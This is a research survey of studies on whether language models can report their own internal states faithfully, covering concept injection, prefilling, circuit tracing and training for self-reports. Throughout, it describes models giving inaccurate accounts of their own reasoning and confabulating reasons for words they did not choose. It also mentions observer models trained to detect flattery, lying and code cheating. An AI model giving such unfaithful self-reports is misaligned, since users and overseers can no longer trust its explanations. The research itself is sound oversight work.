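A decoded belief shows what a model represents, but not how it reached its answer. To learn that, researchers have to trace which internal features contributed to the output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on tasks that included adding 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Combining the two gave 95.

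When asked how it got the answer, Claude said that it added the ones, carried the one and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and anyone who hadn't seen the model's internals would probably have guessed that Claude used it. The method gives the right answer, but it isn't the process Claude used. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human-written text but developed its own method during training.

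Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar technique on Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The trace showed that Claude had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this answer contributed more to the reply than the calculator's result did. A user would have assumed that the number came from the calculator.

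The same approach could test the claim "I assumed the United States because you wrote in English". Researchers would look for features that represent the United States, check whether they contributed to the details about state agencies, and trace what activated them. If the activation came mainly from the words "unemployment insurance", the model would have correctly reported its assumption but given the wrong reason for it. If no such features contributed to those details, the model may not have made any assumption about the country.

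## Changing the internal state to see whether the report follows

A decoded belief can agree with a model's report by coincidence, for instance because both reflect the same default. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the model's internal state without changing the conversation. If the report changes to match the new state, the model can't have inferred it from the conversation alone.

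Even when the report follows the change, the change may have made certain words more likely without acting through the state the model is supposed to report. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) calls this problem causal bypassing, a term from Morris and Plunkett. Much of the debate about these experiments concerns how to rule it out.

### Injected concepts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To obtain a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer, from just before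 the question until the end of the reply.

Because the vector stayed on during the reply, a model could start writing about bread and only then infer from its own text that something was odd. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (both from 2025), succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

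Opus 4.1 succeeded most often when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through its layers. With injections in later layers, it sometimes detected the injection only after the concept had appeared in its reply. In one case it wrote that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters" and then called this odd. It usually failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones dominated the reply. After a strong injection of "dust", it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

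The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed signs of real detection.

An injection might make a model say yes more often, whatever the question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. In small open models, however, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports that injection raised the preference for "yes" almost exactly as much on a factual question whose answer was no as on the introspection question. This held across 40 combinations of layer and strength (r = 0.999) and left almost no sign of introspection. Researchers therefore need to run this control on every model they test.

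### An answer put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to reports about a finished answer. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote a random word such as "bread" into the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. In the next message, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically and correctly called it an accident.

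A model could conclude that the prefilled word "bread" was an accident either by rereading the sentence, working out what it would have said, and finding that "bread" doesn't fit, or by checking its activations from just before the reply, which encode what it was about to say. To distinguish between these, Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations over the sentence, before the prefilled word. This injection didn't change the visible conversation, so a model that relied only on the text would still call the word an accident. Instead, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say that it had meant "bread".

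Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and prefilled words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the word. Several controls narrowed down the explanation:

- Injecting the vector for an unrelated word did not produce the same fall in denials, so the content of the injection mattered.
- Injecting the "bread" vector after the prefilled word, over the question about intent, had no similar effect, so the timing mattered too.
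- In a related experiment, models could often name an injected word and still copy out the sentence it was injected over, which suggests that the injection had not overwritten the text.

The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly over halfway through the layers and was absent at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

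The model answered a question about an earlier reply by using a state that preceded that reply, which is the kind of access it would need to report faithfully how it interpreted an instruction. But its answer was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word "bread". The model claimed the word because it matched an internal state that had played no part in producing it, then made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Likewise, if a model says that it meant to use American rules, this may show only that American rules fit its earlier state, and the reason it gives may be made up.

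It is also unclear whether the model checked anything like an intention. The injected vector may have worked like an extra word in the sentence. If the sentence had mentioned bread, "bread" would have been a natural reply, and the model would presumably have accepted it.

### Removing the vector before asking

In Lindsey's detection experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered the middle third of the layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then switched the steering off, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that its next word was "yes". The model had written nothing while the vector was active, so any effect had to come from the activations stored for the earlier text.

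With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added to the prompt an explanation of how a transformer can draw on its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this added text, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Answers to factual questions with obvious answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. But for questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts these answers shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from the injection changing answers the model was unsure of.

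Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. It had to answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to write the injected word couldn't help it answer correctly. They measured success in bits, where 0 means the answers carry no information about the concept and 3.17 means they always identify it. The best of 24 prompts yielded 1.66 bits. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread".

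The researchers read these answers from an intermediate layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step early. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. So when a model denies making an assumption, its activations may still contain the information needed to report it. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to avoid such claims, but they did not test this.

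The wording of the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. Asking vaguely whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68% accuracy with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% with the same document that had helped Qwen. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) likewise found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the framing of the prompt changed the amount of introspective vocabulary about twice as much as steering did. A test that uses only one wording to ask models how they read an instruction could easily miss or underestimate their ability to report it.

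### Which parts of the model produce the report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection leads to a "yes" in Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of features, which they call gates, that push the model towards "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond weakly to injections in various directions. When an injection activates some evidence carriers, they suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "yes".

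To test this account, the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to their injection values in a run without an injection, the model falsely claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

The ability to detect an injected thought appears to come from training that follows a model's initial training to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about equally often with and without an injection. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, first distinguished the two cases when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. Training also seems to limit the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from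 zero to 7.3%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that is easier to score. A prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The text is identical in every case, and only the first word of the reply counts, so the model can't learn anything from its own output. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

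| Model | Named the altered token | Answered "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 87.8% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. When the researchers used shuffled digits as labels, Llama answered "none" correctly only 13.3% of the time. They also kept only the 300 concepts each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy would be lower for an arbitrary concept.

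The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Thirty-two heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported any change. One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, influenced which position it named. When the researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another, the models named the position used for the router heads in 38–40% of trials and the one used for the gate heads in 3–5%.

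A report about an assumed country could work similarly, with one mechanism controlling whether the model reports an assumption and another supplying the country. The model might then output "I assumed no particular country" only because the first mechanism blocked the report.

Neither study shows that the internal state behind a report also guides the model's ordinary behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues looked for such a shared cause in their models trained to make choices for fictitious characters. They disabled layers and traced influences, and found that models with faithful reports represented the characters' preferences in the same place that appeared to produce the reports. Their method can distinguish groups of models, but it can't show whether an individual report is faithful.

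### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

To report usefully on how it interpreted a vague instruction, a model must identify the assumption it made, not just detect that it made one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can often detect a concept injected into their internal state without being able to identify it. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 74.8% of cases, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected.

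In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen just before it replied. The model detected injections almost as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the reply than wrong ones. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, then guesses what it is, and that continued steering pulls some guesses towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their behaviour with plausible guesses.

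They also tested whether this kind of prompt in particular makes Qwen prone to answering yes. They asked it whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, and at many layers it answered yes as often as it did when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, in 29% of replies it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer it detected its own injections at a higher rate than either of these, so some of the effect remained.

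Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found information about the specific concept after removing the vector. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept can persist in the activations and influence a choice from a list without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

The problem with Qwen's apples could also affect research on how models interpret instructions. A model that detects only that it made an assumption may report "the United States" because that is the usual answer. If researchers steer a model towards the United States, they can't tell whether its report is such a guess or draws on its internal state, so they should steer it towards countries it rarely assumes.

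### Altered activations or odd inputs

In Lindsey's detection experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" into the prompt. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also labelled many of these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

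Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. Zou and colleagues think this could still be introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change, does not come from reading the output, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. In their task, the models seldom named the concept word's position when the word itself was in the list and nothing was injected. However, one unexpected word is a much milder irregularity than twenty lines of obsessive text.

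A model that can't distinguish a state caused by the prompt from one caused by an injection may also be unable to identify which words in the prompt led to an assumption. This matters more when the user wants to know why the model assumed a particular country. It matters little if they only want to know which country it assumed, because such an assumption normally does come from the prompt.

Singh and colleagues also criticised experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", labelled according to the model's activations, and asked it to label new sentences. Classifiers that used only representations of the individual words, before any processing in context, did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels from an arbitrary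 direction in the activations, so that they no longer correlated with the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

In a second experiment, models predicted how strongly they would favour their own knowledge over a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Classifiers that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", chose the correct level out of three 50–57% of the time, compared with 42–54% for the models. The models could therefore have made their predictions from the input alone. This criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, where the input stays the same.

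### How much a report has to prove

Singh and colleagues say that introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order process, which they compare to reflection in some programming languages. Any program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. By contrast, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The rule would reliably detect many injections without monitoring anything in their sense.

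They would consider the case stronger if an internal feature responded to several kinds of abnormality, if the model used that feature in later computations (for example, to express doubt), and if the feature tracked the intervention itself instead of a side effect such as larger activations. They offer no direct test for a second-order process, and they say that even passing their three-way test would not show that a model has one.

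The simple rule would meet Comșa and Shanahan's weaker definition, which requires only that the report be accurate and causally linked to the state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also require that the information be unavailable to outsiders who lack special access, and say that their results do not establish second-order monitoring. The weaker definition is enough for checking "I assumed the United States", but a simple mechanism may work for only one kind of report. Lindsey considers a collection of narrow circuits the most prosaic explanation of the Claude results. If so, a model that reliably reports which country it assumed may still be unable to report which audience it assumed.

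### When examples change the report

Researchers sometimes put example answers in a prompt to show a model what kind of report they want. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad tested whether such examples can make the report stop matching the intervention it should describe. Konrad steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards joy, anger, fear or calm and collected their answers to introspective questions. Konrad then asked the same models, without steering, how they would answer under a named intervention, such as steering towards joy. Some prompts included four example answers produced by steering towards a different emotion.

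Konrad measured the pull of the wrong examples as

$$\Delta = S(R, Y_{\text{wrong}}) - S(R, Y_{\text{named}}),$$

where $R$ is the report, $Y_{\text{wrong}}$ and $Y_{\text{named}}$ are the answers given under the two kinds of steering, and $S$ measures how many content words two texts share. A positive value means that the report resembles the wrong answer more.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
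|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

The effect is small, since the steered answers themselves scored between −0.75 and −0.96. In a separate test, the models' shift towards the wrong answers fell close to zero when they had to state correctly which emotion the examples came from. Gemma and Llama shifted towards the wrong answers again when they had to attribute the examples to the named emotion instead.

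The experiment shows that example reports can change a model's report even when the intervention stays the same. It can't show that models ignore their internal states when reporting on them, because the model writing the report was never steered and so had no altered state to read. Researchers testing how models report their interpretations should leave out example reports, or vary the country in them and check that the results hold.

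### A proposed experiment for readings

Researchers could adapt these methods to the country a model assumes. The following design is a proposal, not a published study. It needs a model whose activations researchers can edit:

1. Choose vague prompts such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". For each, write a general opening to the answer and check that readers from several countries can't tell which country it describes.
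2. Make vectors for several countries that the model seldom assumes, such as Germany, Canada and Japan, from pairs of prompts that differ only in the country they name.
3. Run the model over a prompt and its fixed opening with one of the vectors added in the middle layers, and store the resulting activations.
4. Remove the vector and make two copies of the conversation. In one, let the model continue its answer. In the other, ask "Which country did you have in mind when you wrote that, if any?", with numbered options in shuffled order.

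The continuation shows whether the vector changed the model's reading. If the model goes on to describe German benefits, the stored activations steered the answer towards Germany, and the report should name Germany. The fixed text has to stop before the answer depends on the country, because if it were a complete general answer, "no particular country" could be an accurate report of the model's reading whatever the model represented internally.

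To measure causal bypassing, the researchers would also ask questions that should not depend on the assumption, such as "Name any country" or "Which country did my message mention?". The effect specific to the report is then

$$E = \big(r_{\text{steered}} - r_{\text{unsteered}}\big) - \big(q_{\text{steered}} - q_{\text{unsteered}}\big),$$

where $r$ is how often the report names Germany and $q$ how often the answers to the other questions do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering raises $r$ from 5% to 45% and $q$ from 5% to 15%. The specific effect is 40 − 10, or 30 percentage points.

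Further controls would address the other objections:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Add a random vector, or one for "bread" | Whether any disturbance makes the model name a country |
| Add the Germany vector only over the final question | Whether the state has to be present before and during the answer |
| Mention Germany in passing in the prompt, without steering | Whether the model names any country that is prominent in its context |
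| Show the same text to a second, unsteered model | Whether the text gives the country away |
| Reword the final question several times | Whether the result depends on one prompt |

The main comparison is between the continuation and the report:

| Continuation | Report | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Describes Germany | Names Germany, and the other questions hardly change | The report depends on the state that set the reading |
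| Describes Germany | Names Germany, but so do answers to the other questions | The vector makes the model name Germany in general, so the result says little about access |
| Describes Germany | Names the United States or no country | The model doesn't report an assumption that guides its answer |
| Stays general or describes another country | Names Germany | The report follows a state that doesn't control the answer, so it isn't faithful |
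| Stays general or describes another country | Names the United States or no country | The vector was probably too weak, and the test is inconclusive |

In the third case, the researchers could use the logit lens to see whether "Germany" is the most likely answer in earlier layers but not in later ones. If so, the model has the information but doesn't express it, and it might do so if the question were worded differently.

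An assumption that researchers add may be stronger or cruder than one the model makes itself. To match ordinary use more closely, they could replace the vector with activations recorded from the same model while it was responding to the same vague prompt with an answer about Germany. The report should then name Germany, even though the visible text is still general.

None of these versions tests the reason a model gives for its reading. To test "because you wrote in English", researchers would have to alter the activations that represent the prompt's language, check that this changes the country, and see whether the model stops citing English as the reason. That would be harder to do cleanly, because the model would still have the English prompt as input.

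## Training models to report more faithfully

Developers train chatbots to make accurate statements about the world, but rarely check what the chatbots say about themselves. Models may therefore report poorly because they lack practice. Researchers can train them by measuring what drives a model's behaviour, teaching the model to state it, and testing the model on cases unlike the training examples. Training treats reports that match the measurements as correct, so it rewards any method that produces a match, including methods that need no self-knowledge.

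### Preferences instilled by training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, knew the causes because they had created them. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of decision. Macbeth buys condos, for example, and Thor buys refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. A character picks the option with the higher score,

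$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ the character's weight. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means training them further, on 50 choices per character. The weights never appeared in the examples, so the models had to learn them from the choices.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model was using. These estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

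| Correlation of reported weights with the weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain these results, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They used the intended weights as labels, even though the models had ended up using slightly different ones. The differences probably reflected common sense, and the researchers didn't want the models to score well by reporting it.

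They also tested the models' native preferences, using 100 new characters who had not appeared in the training. To choose a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, a model had to rely on its own ideas about what he would like. Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because most of what users want explained was not instilled in an experiment. But common sense can also help a model report accurately. If it believes most people like cheap cereal, it can choose accordingly and report that belief without examining its own behaviour. The experiment didn't check whether another model could have guessed the weights equally well.

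Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Training on choices may also have taught the models to describe the weights without introspection. In a simple example from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with randomly assigned words, then asked it what its first word would be. It got better at predicting the word without having practised such predictions, but it may only have learned to link each question with a word and produce that word whenever the question came up.

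An attribute weight resembles a default reading in that both influence many answers without appearing in the text, and researchers can estimate both from a large enough sample. A model that can report giving ceiling height more weight than natural light might also be able to report that it usually assumes a question is about the United States. But Macbeth's weights are the same for every condo, while a model's reading of "unemployment insurance and its coverage" can change from run to run. The user in Leipzig wants to know about one particular run. The condo questions also list the five attributes, whereas the unemployment prompt doesn't mention country or audience, so the model would first have to recognise that it had made assumptions about them.

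### Learning from edits to real prompts

Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their automated search, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, up to 30 times.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags surprising behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and reruns the model after each edit, to see what changes how often the behaviour occurs.
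4. A judge model checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

Some of the causes were ways the model had interpreted the prompt. When asked for a script introduction to the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma wrote about the actor's secret philanthropy, apparently because it took "gave" to mean charitable giving. The philanthropy disappeared when the investigator changed "Crew" to "Fans".

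For training, the researchers turned the experiments into claims that a specific edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims that fell in between. The false claims were also plausible, because they were about edits the investigator had thought worth trying.

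Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each learned to give yes-or-no judgments on roughly 40,000 claims about their own answers. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one had investigated itself, so its improvement can't have come from a stronger model's findings.

The researchers then tested both models on planted hints, which were not part of the training. One kind was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the other was a cue in an exam question. The table shows how often each model said that removing the hint would change its answer:

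| Model | Opinion had mattered | Opinion had not | Exam cue had mattered | Exam cue had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |

Both models improved, though the larger one still missed most of the hints that had influenced it. Earlier training had carried over only between similar tasks, such as from one format of hint to another.

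On new CHIVE claims, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read their transcripts. When the researchers included claims with vaguer causes, which they had at first filtered out, the trained models did slightly better than Opus.

Users are more likely to ask an open question, such as "Why did you answer that way?", so the researchers also trained models to reproduce the investigator's explanations. When asked why it had given a hinted answer, the larger model was right about the hint's role in 68% of cases, up from 59%. Opus, given the same transcripts, was right in 64%. The smaller model did not improve. It learned to attribute its verdict to the user's opinion, but not to recognize when this was true. It gave that explanation in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 82% of those where it had not.

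On other behaviours, explanations from the trained models helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped, but mostly for decisions based on short lists of attributes. A vague instruction is more like the open-ended prompts in CHIVE.

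Label quality may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of training. The researchers measured the effect of every edit, but they expected many of the investigator's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete.

### Rewarding explanations that help a reader

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its reasoning helps a second model predict its answer to an altered question. They train the model to imitate reasoning that leads to a correct prediction and to avoid reasoning that misleads the second model. When the reasoning leaves out a cue's influence on the answer, the model rewrites it to include that influence. Training with these rewritten examples was five times as efficient as using only reasoning the model had produced unaided.

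For planted cues, they score the reader by

$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})},$$

where TPR is the share of influential cues the reader detects, and FPR is the share of harmless cues it wrongly blames. This score rose by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. On more varied changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", the reader's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. A prompt's language doesn't argue for any answer, so this training may not help a model report its influence.

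*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train a model so that its description of its behaviour in one conversation matches what it does in another. In principle, the model could achieve this by changing its behaviour to fit the description. For example, a chatbot that claims to ask for the user's country before giving legal information could start asking. This would benefit users, but researchers who wanted to know how the chatbot had been interpreting vague questions would have changed the behaviour they were studying.

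### Can another model learn the same thing?

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the test with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model being described did.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found a self-advantage with the same pair of models. In their main experiment, models described what kind of text activated a given internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama did better than Qwen, and better overall than a Llama model nine times its size. But the features were vectors from Llama 3.1 8B's own activations, and the larger model did much better once it was trained to translate them into its own activations. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did about as well as Llama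 3.1 8B itself. Similarity to the model being explained therefore accounts for much of the advantage.

In another experiment, the models predicted how replacing some activations would change an output. Qwen was right about itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama predicting Qwen. Llama was right about itself 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen predicting Llama.

The hint experiment is closest to asking a model for the cause of its reading. The models had to say whether removing a hint would change an answer, and what the new answer would be. The table shows how often both parts were right:

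| Model being explained | Explained by Llama | Explained by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen | 14.6% | 62.7% |

Li and colleagues point out that each model explains itself better than it explains the other. But the usual test for privileged access compares how well different models explain the same model, and Qwen explains Llama better than Llama does. Llama had hardly learned the task, since it did slightly worse after training than before. If Llama explains every model badly and Qwen is easier to predict, the same pattern would appear without any self-knowledge. The two studies' results on hints therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

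Karvonen and colleagues suggest that any advantage models have on questions about themselves may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues found no such advantage for hints either. They also suggest that with such varied training data, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and that any private information could only refine that knowledge.

Whether a model can simulate its own answer may also matter. A model can work out how it would have answered a multiple-choice question without the hint, because the answer is a single letter. Many of the CHIVE claims concern answers of several hundred words, which are too long to simulate before saying yes or no.

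In November 2026, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reported a much larger advantage. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant, and training rewards it only for accuracy. Across tests that included flattery, lying and cheating on code, the observer's average AUC was 0.907 (guessing gives 0.5). Two larger models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647.

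The size of that gap is hard to interpret. Another outside model, which had no such training and only read the transcripts, scored 0.828. The two trained outsiders may have been poor judges, or the training may have suited them badly. The researchers also didn't repeat the comparison with the roles reversed.

More promisingly for users, training the observer raised the AUC of the assistant's own answers to follow-up questions from 0.776 to 0.892, though the researchers don't know why.

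### Reports that keep up with behaviour

Training a model to report on itself can change its behaviour, and the labels then describe the model as it used to be. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this problem to test whether reports follow a model's current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{report}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{current}}\big).$$

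The first term measures how much the model's reports differ from the labels, which record how the original model's answers changed when researchers removed a cue. The second term penalises changes in the model's ordinary answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

The model's behaviour still changed somewhat. Where it now differed from the original model's, the reports fit the current behaviour better in 79% of cases for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. A model that had merely memorised the labels would have described the original behaviour. Without the penalty, the reports matched the original model's behaviour better.

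In another experiment, the researchers also trained the model to answer nonsense questions, but didn't train it on any reports about those answers. The model correctly reported how removing a hint would affect its answers 90.5% of the time, while a model without the nonsense training could only guess.

Replacing internal activations at many different positions tended to move the answer and the report in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. The model seems to reuse the computation behind its answers when it writes its reports. Simulation would explain this, since every question about a report includes the original prompt, so the model can work out what it would answer without the hint.

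When the researchers added random errors to the labels, reports followed current behaviour only if at least about 70% of the labels were right. But reports also followed current behaviour, though less accurately, when all the labels came from Llama, whose labels matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Guo and colleagues accept that agreement with the labels is not the only factor. If the result holds more widely, developers could reuse the same labels through several updates of a chatbot.

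### Making labels for readings

No study in this group trained a model to report how it read a vague instruction, but the CHIVE method could provide the labels:

1. Collect several hundred vague prompts about matters such as taxes, benefits and health care, in several languages. Include many that the model doesn't usually answer with American rules.
2. Run each prompt 30 times and have coders label the country in every answer.
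3. Change one cue at a time, run the edited prompt 30 times, and label those answers too.
4. Turn each edit into a question about the original answer, and use the measured change as the label.
5. Train the model on these questions while penalising changes in its ordinary answers, then rerun the original prompts to check that its readings haven't shifted.

Suppose the model uses American rules in 70% of its answers to the unemployment prompt, in none when the prompt is translated into Chinese, and in 65% when "support for people out of work" replaces "unemployment insurance". The question "Would you have been much less likely to use American rules if I had written in Chinese?" is then labeled "yes", and the same question about replacing the term is labeled "no". For an open-ended report, the label could be "Mainly because you wrote in English, though I would have answered differently about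 three times in ten."

Using fewer runs would waste data. With the 10 runs per version that CHIVE used for training data, the standard error of a change from 70% is about 20 points. Nearly half of the edits with no real effect would appear to change the reading by more than 15 points, and most of these would fall in the range that CHIVE discards. With 30 runs, about a fifth of the edits with no real effect would appear to change the reading that much.

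For part of its training, the observer study used labels that took less work to produce. The researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its answer. They then deleted the instruction and trained the observer to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. The same method could train a model to report its readings. The hidden instruction could be "The user lives in Canada", and the researchers would know the correct reading without coding the answer. But after they delete the instruction, the model processes the answer without it, so the activations that produced the answer are gone and only the text can still show that the model assumed Canada. The model would learn to reread its answers carefully, which helps it name the reading but not the cause.

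### Reciting the default

In the jurisdiction audit, when American models answered in English without a system prompt and settled on one country, they nearly always assumed the United States. Training on reports about such answers would reward a model for saying "I assumed the United States" every time. If language is usually the cause, the model could also learn to add "because you wrote in English". The smaller model in the CHIVE study learned something similar: it cited the user's opinion as a reason for its answer almost as often when the opinion had no effect as when it did.

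Hase and Potts's score is zero for a model that always reports that the prompt's language mattered, because the model is right in every case where it did but wrong in every case where it didn't. The training examples should include equal numbers of both kinds of case within each language and topic. Otherwise, the model might learn to report that the language mattered whenever the prompt is in English.

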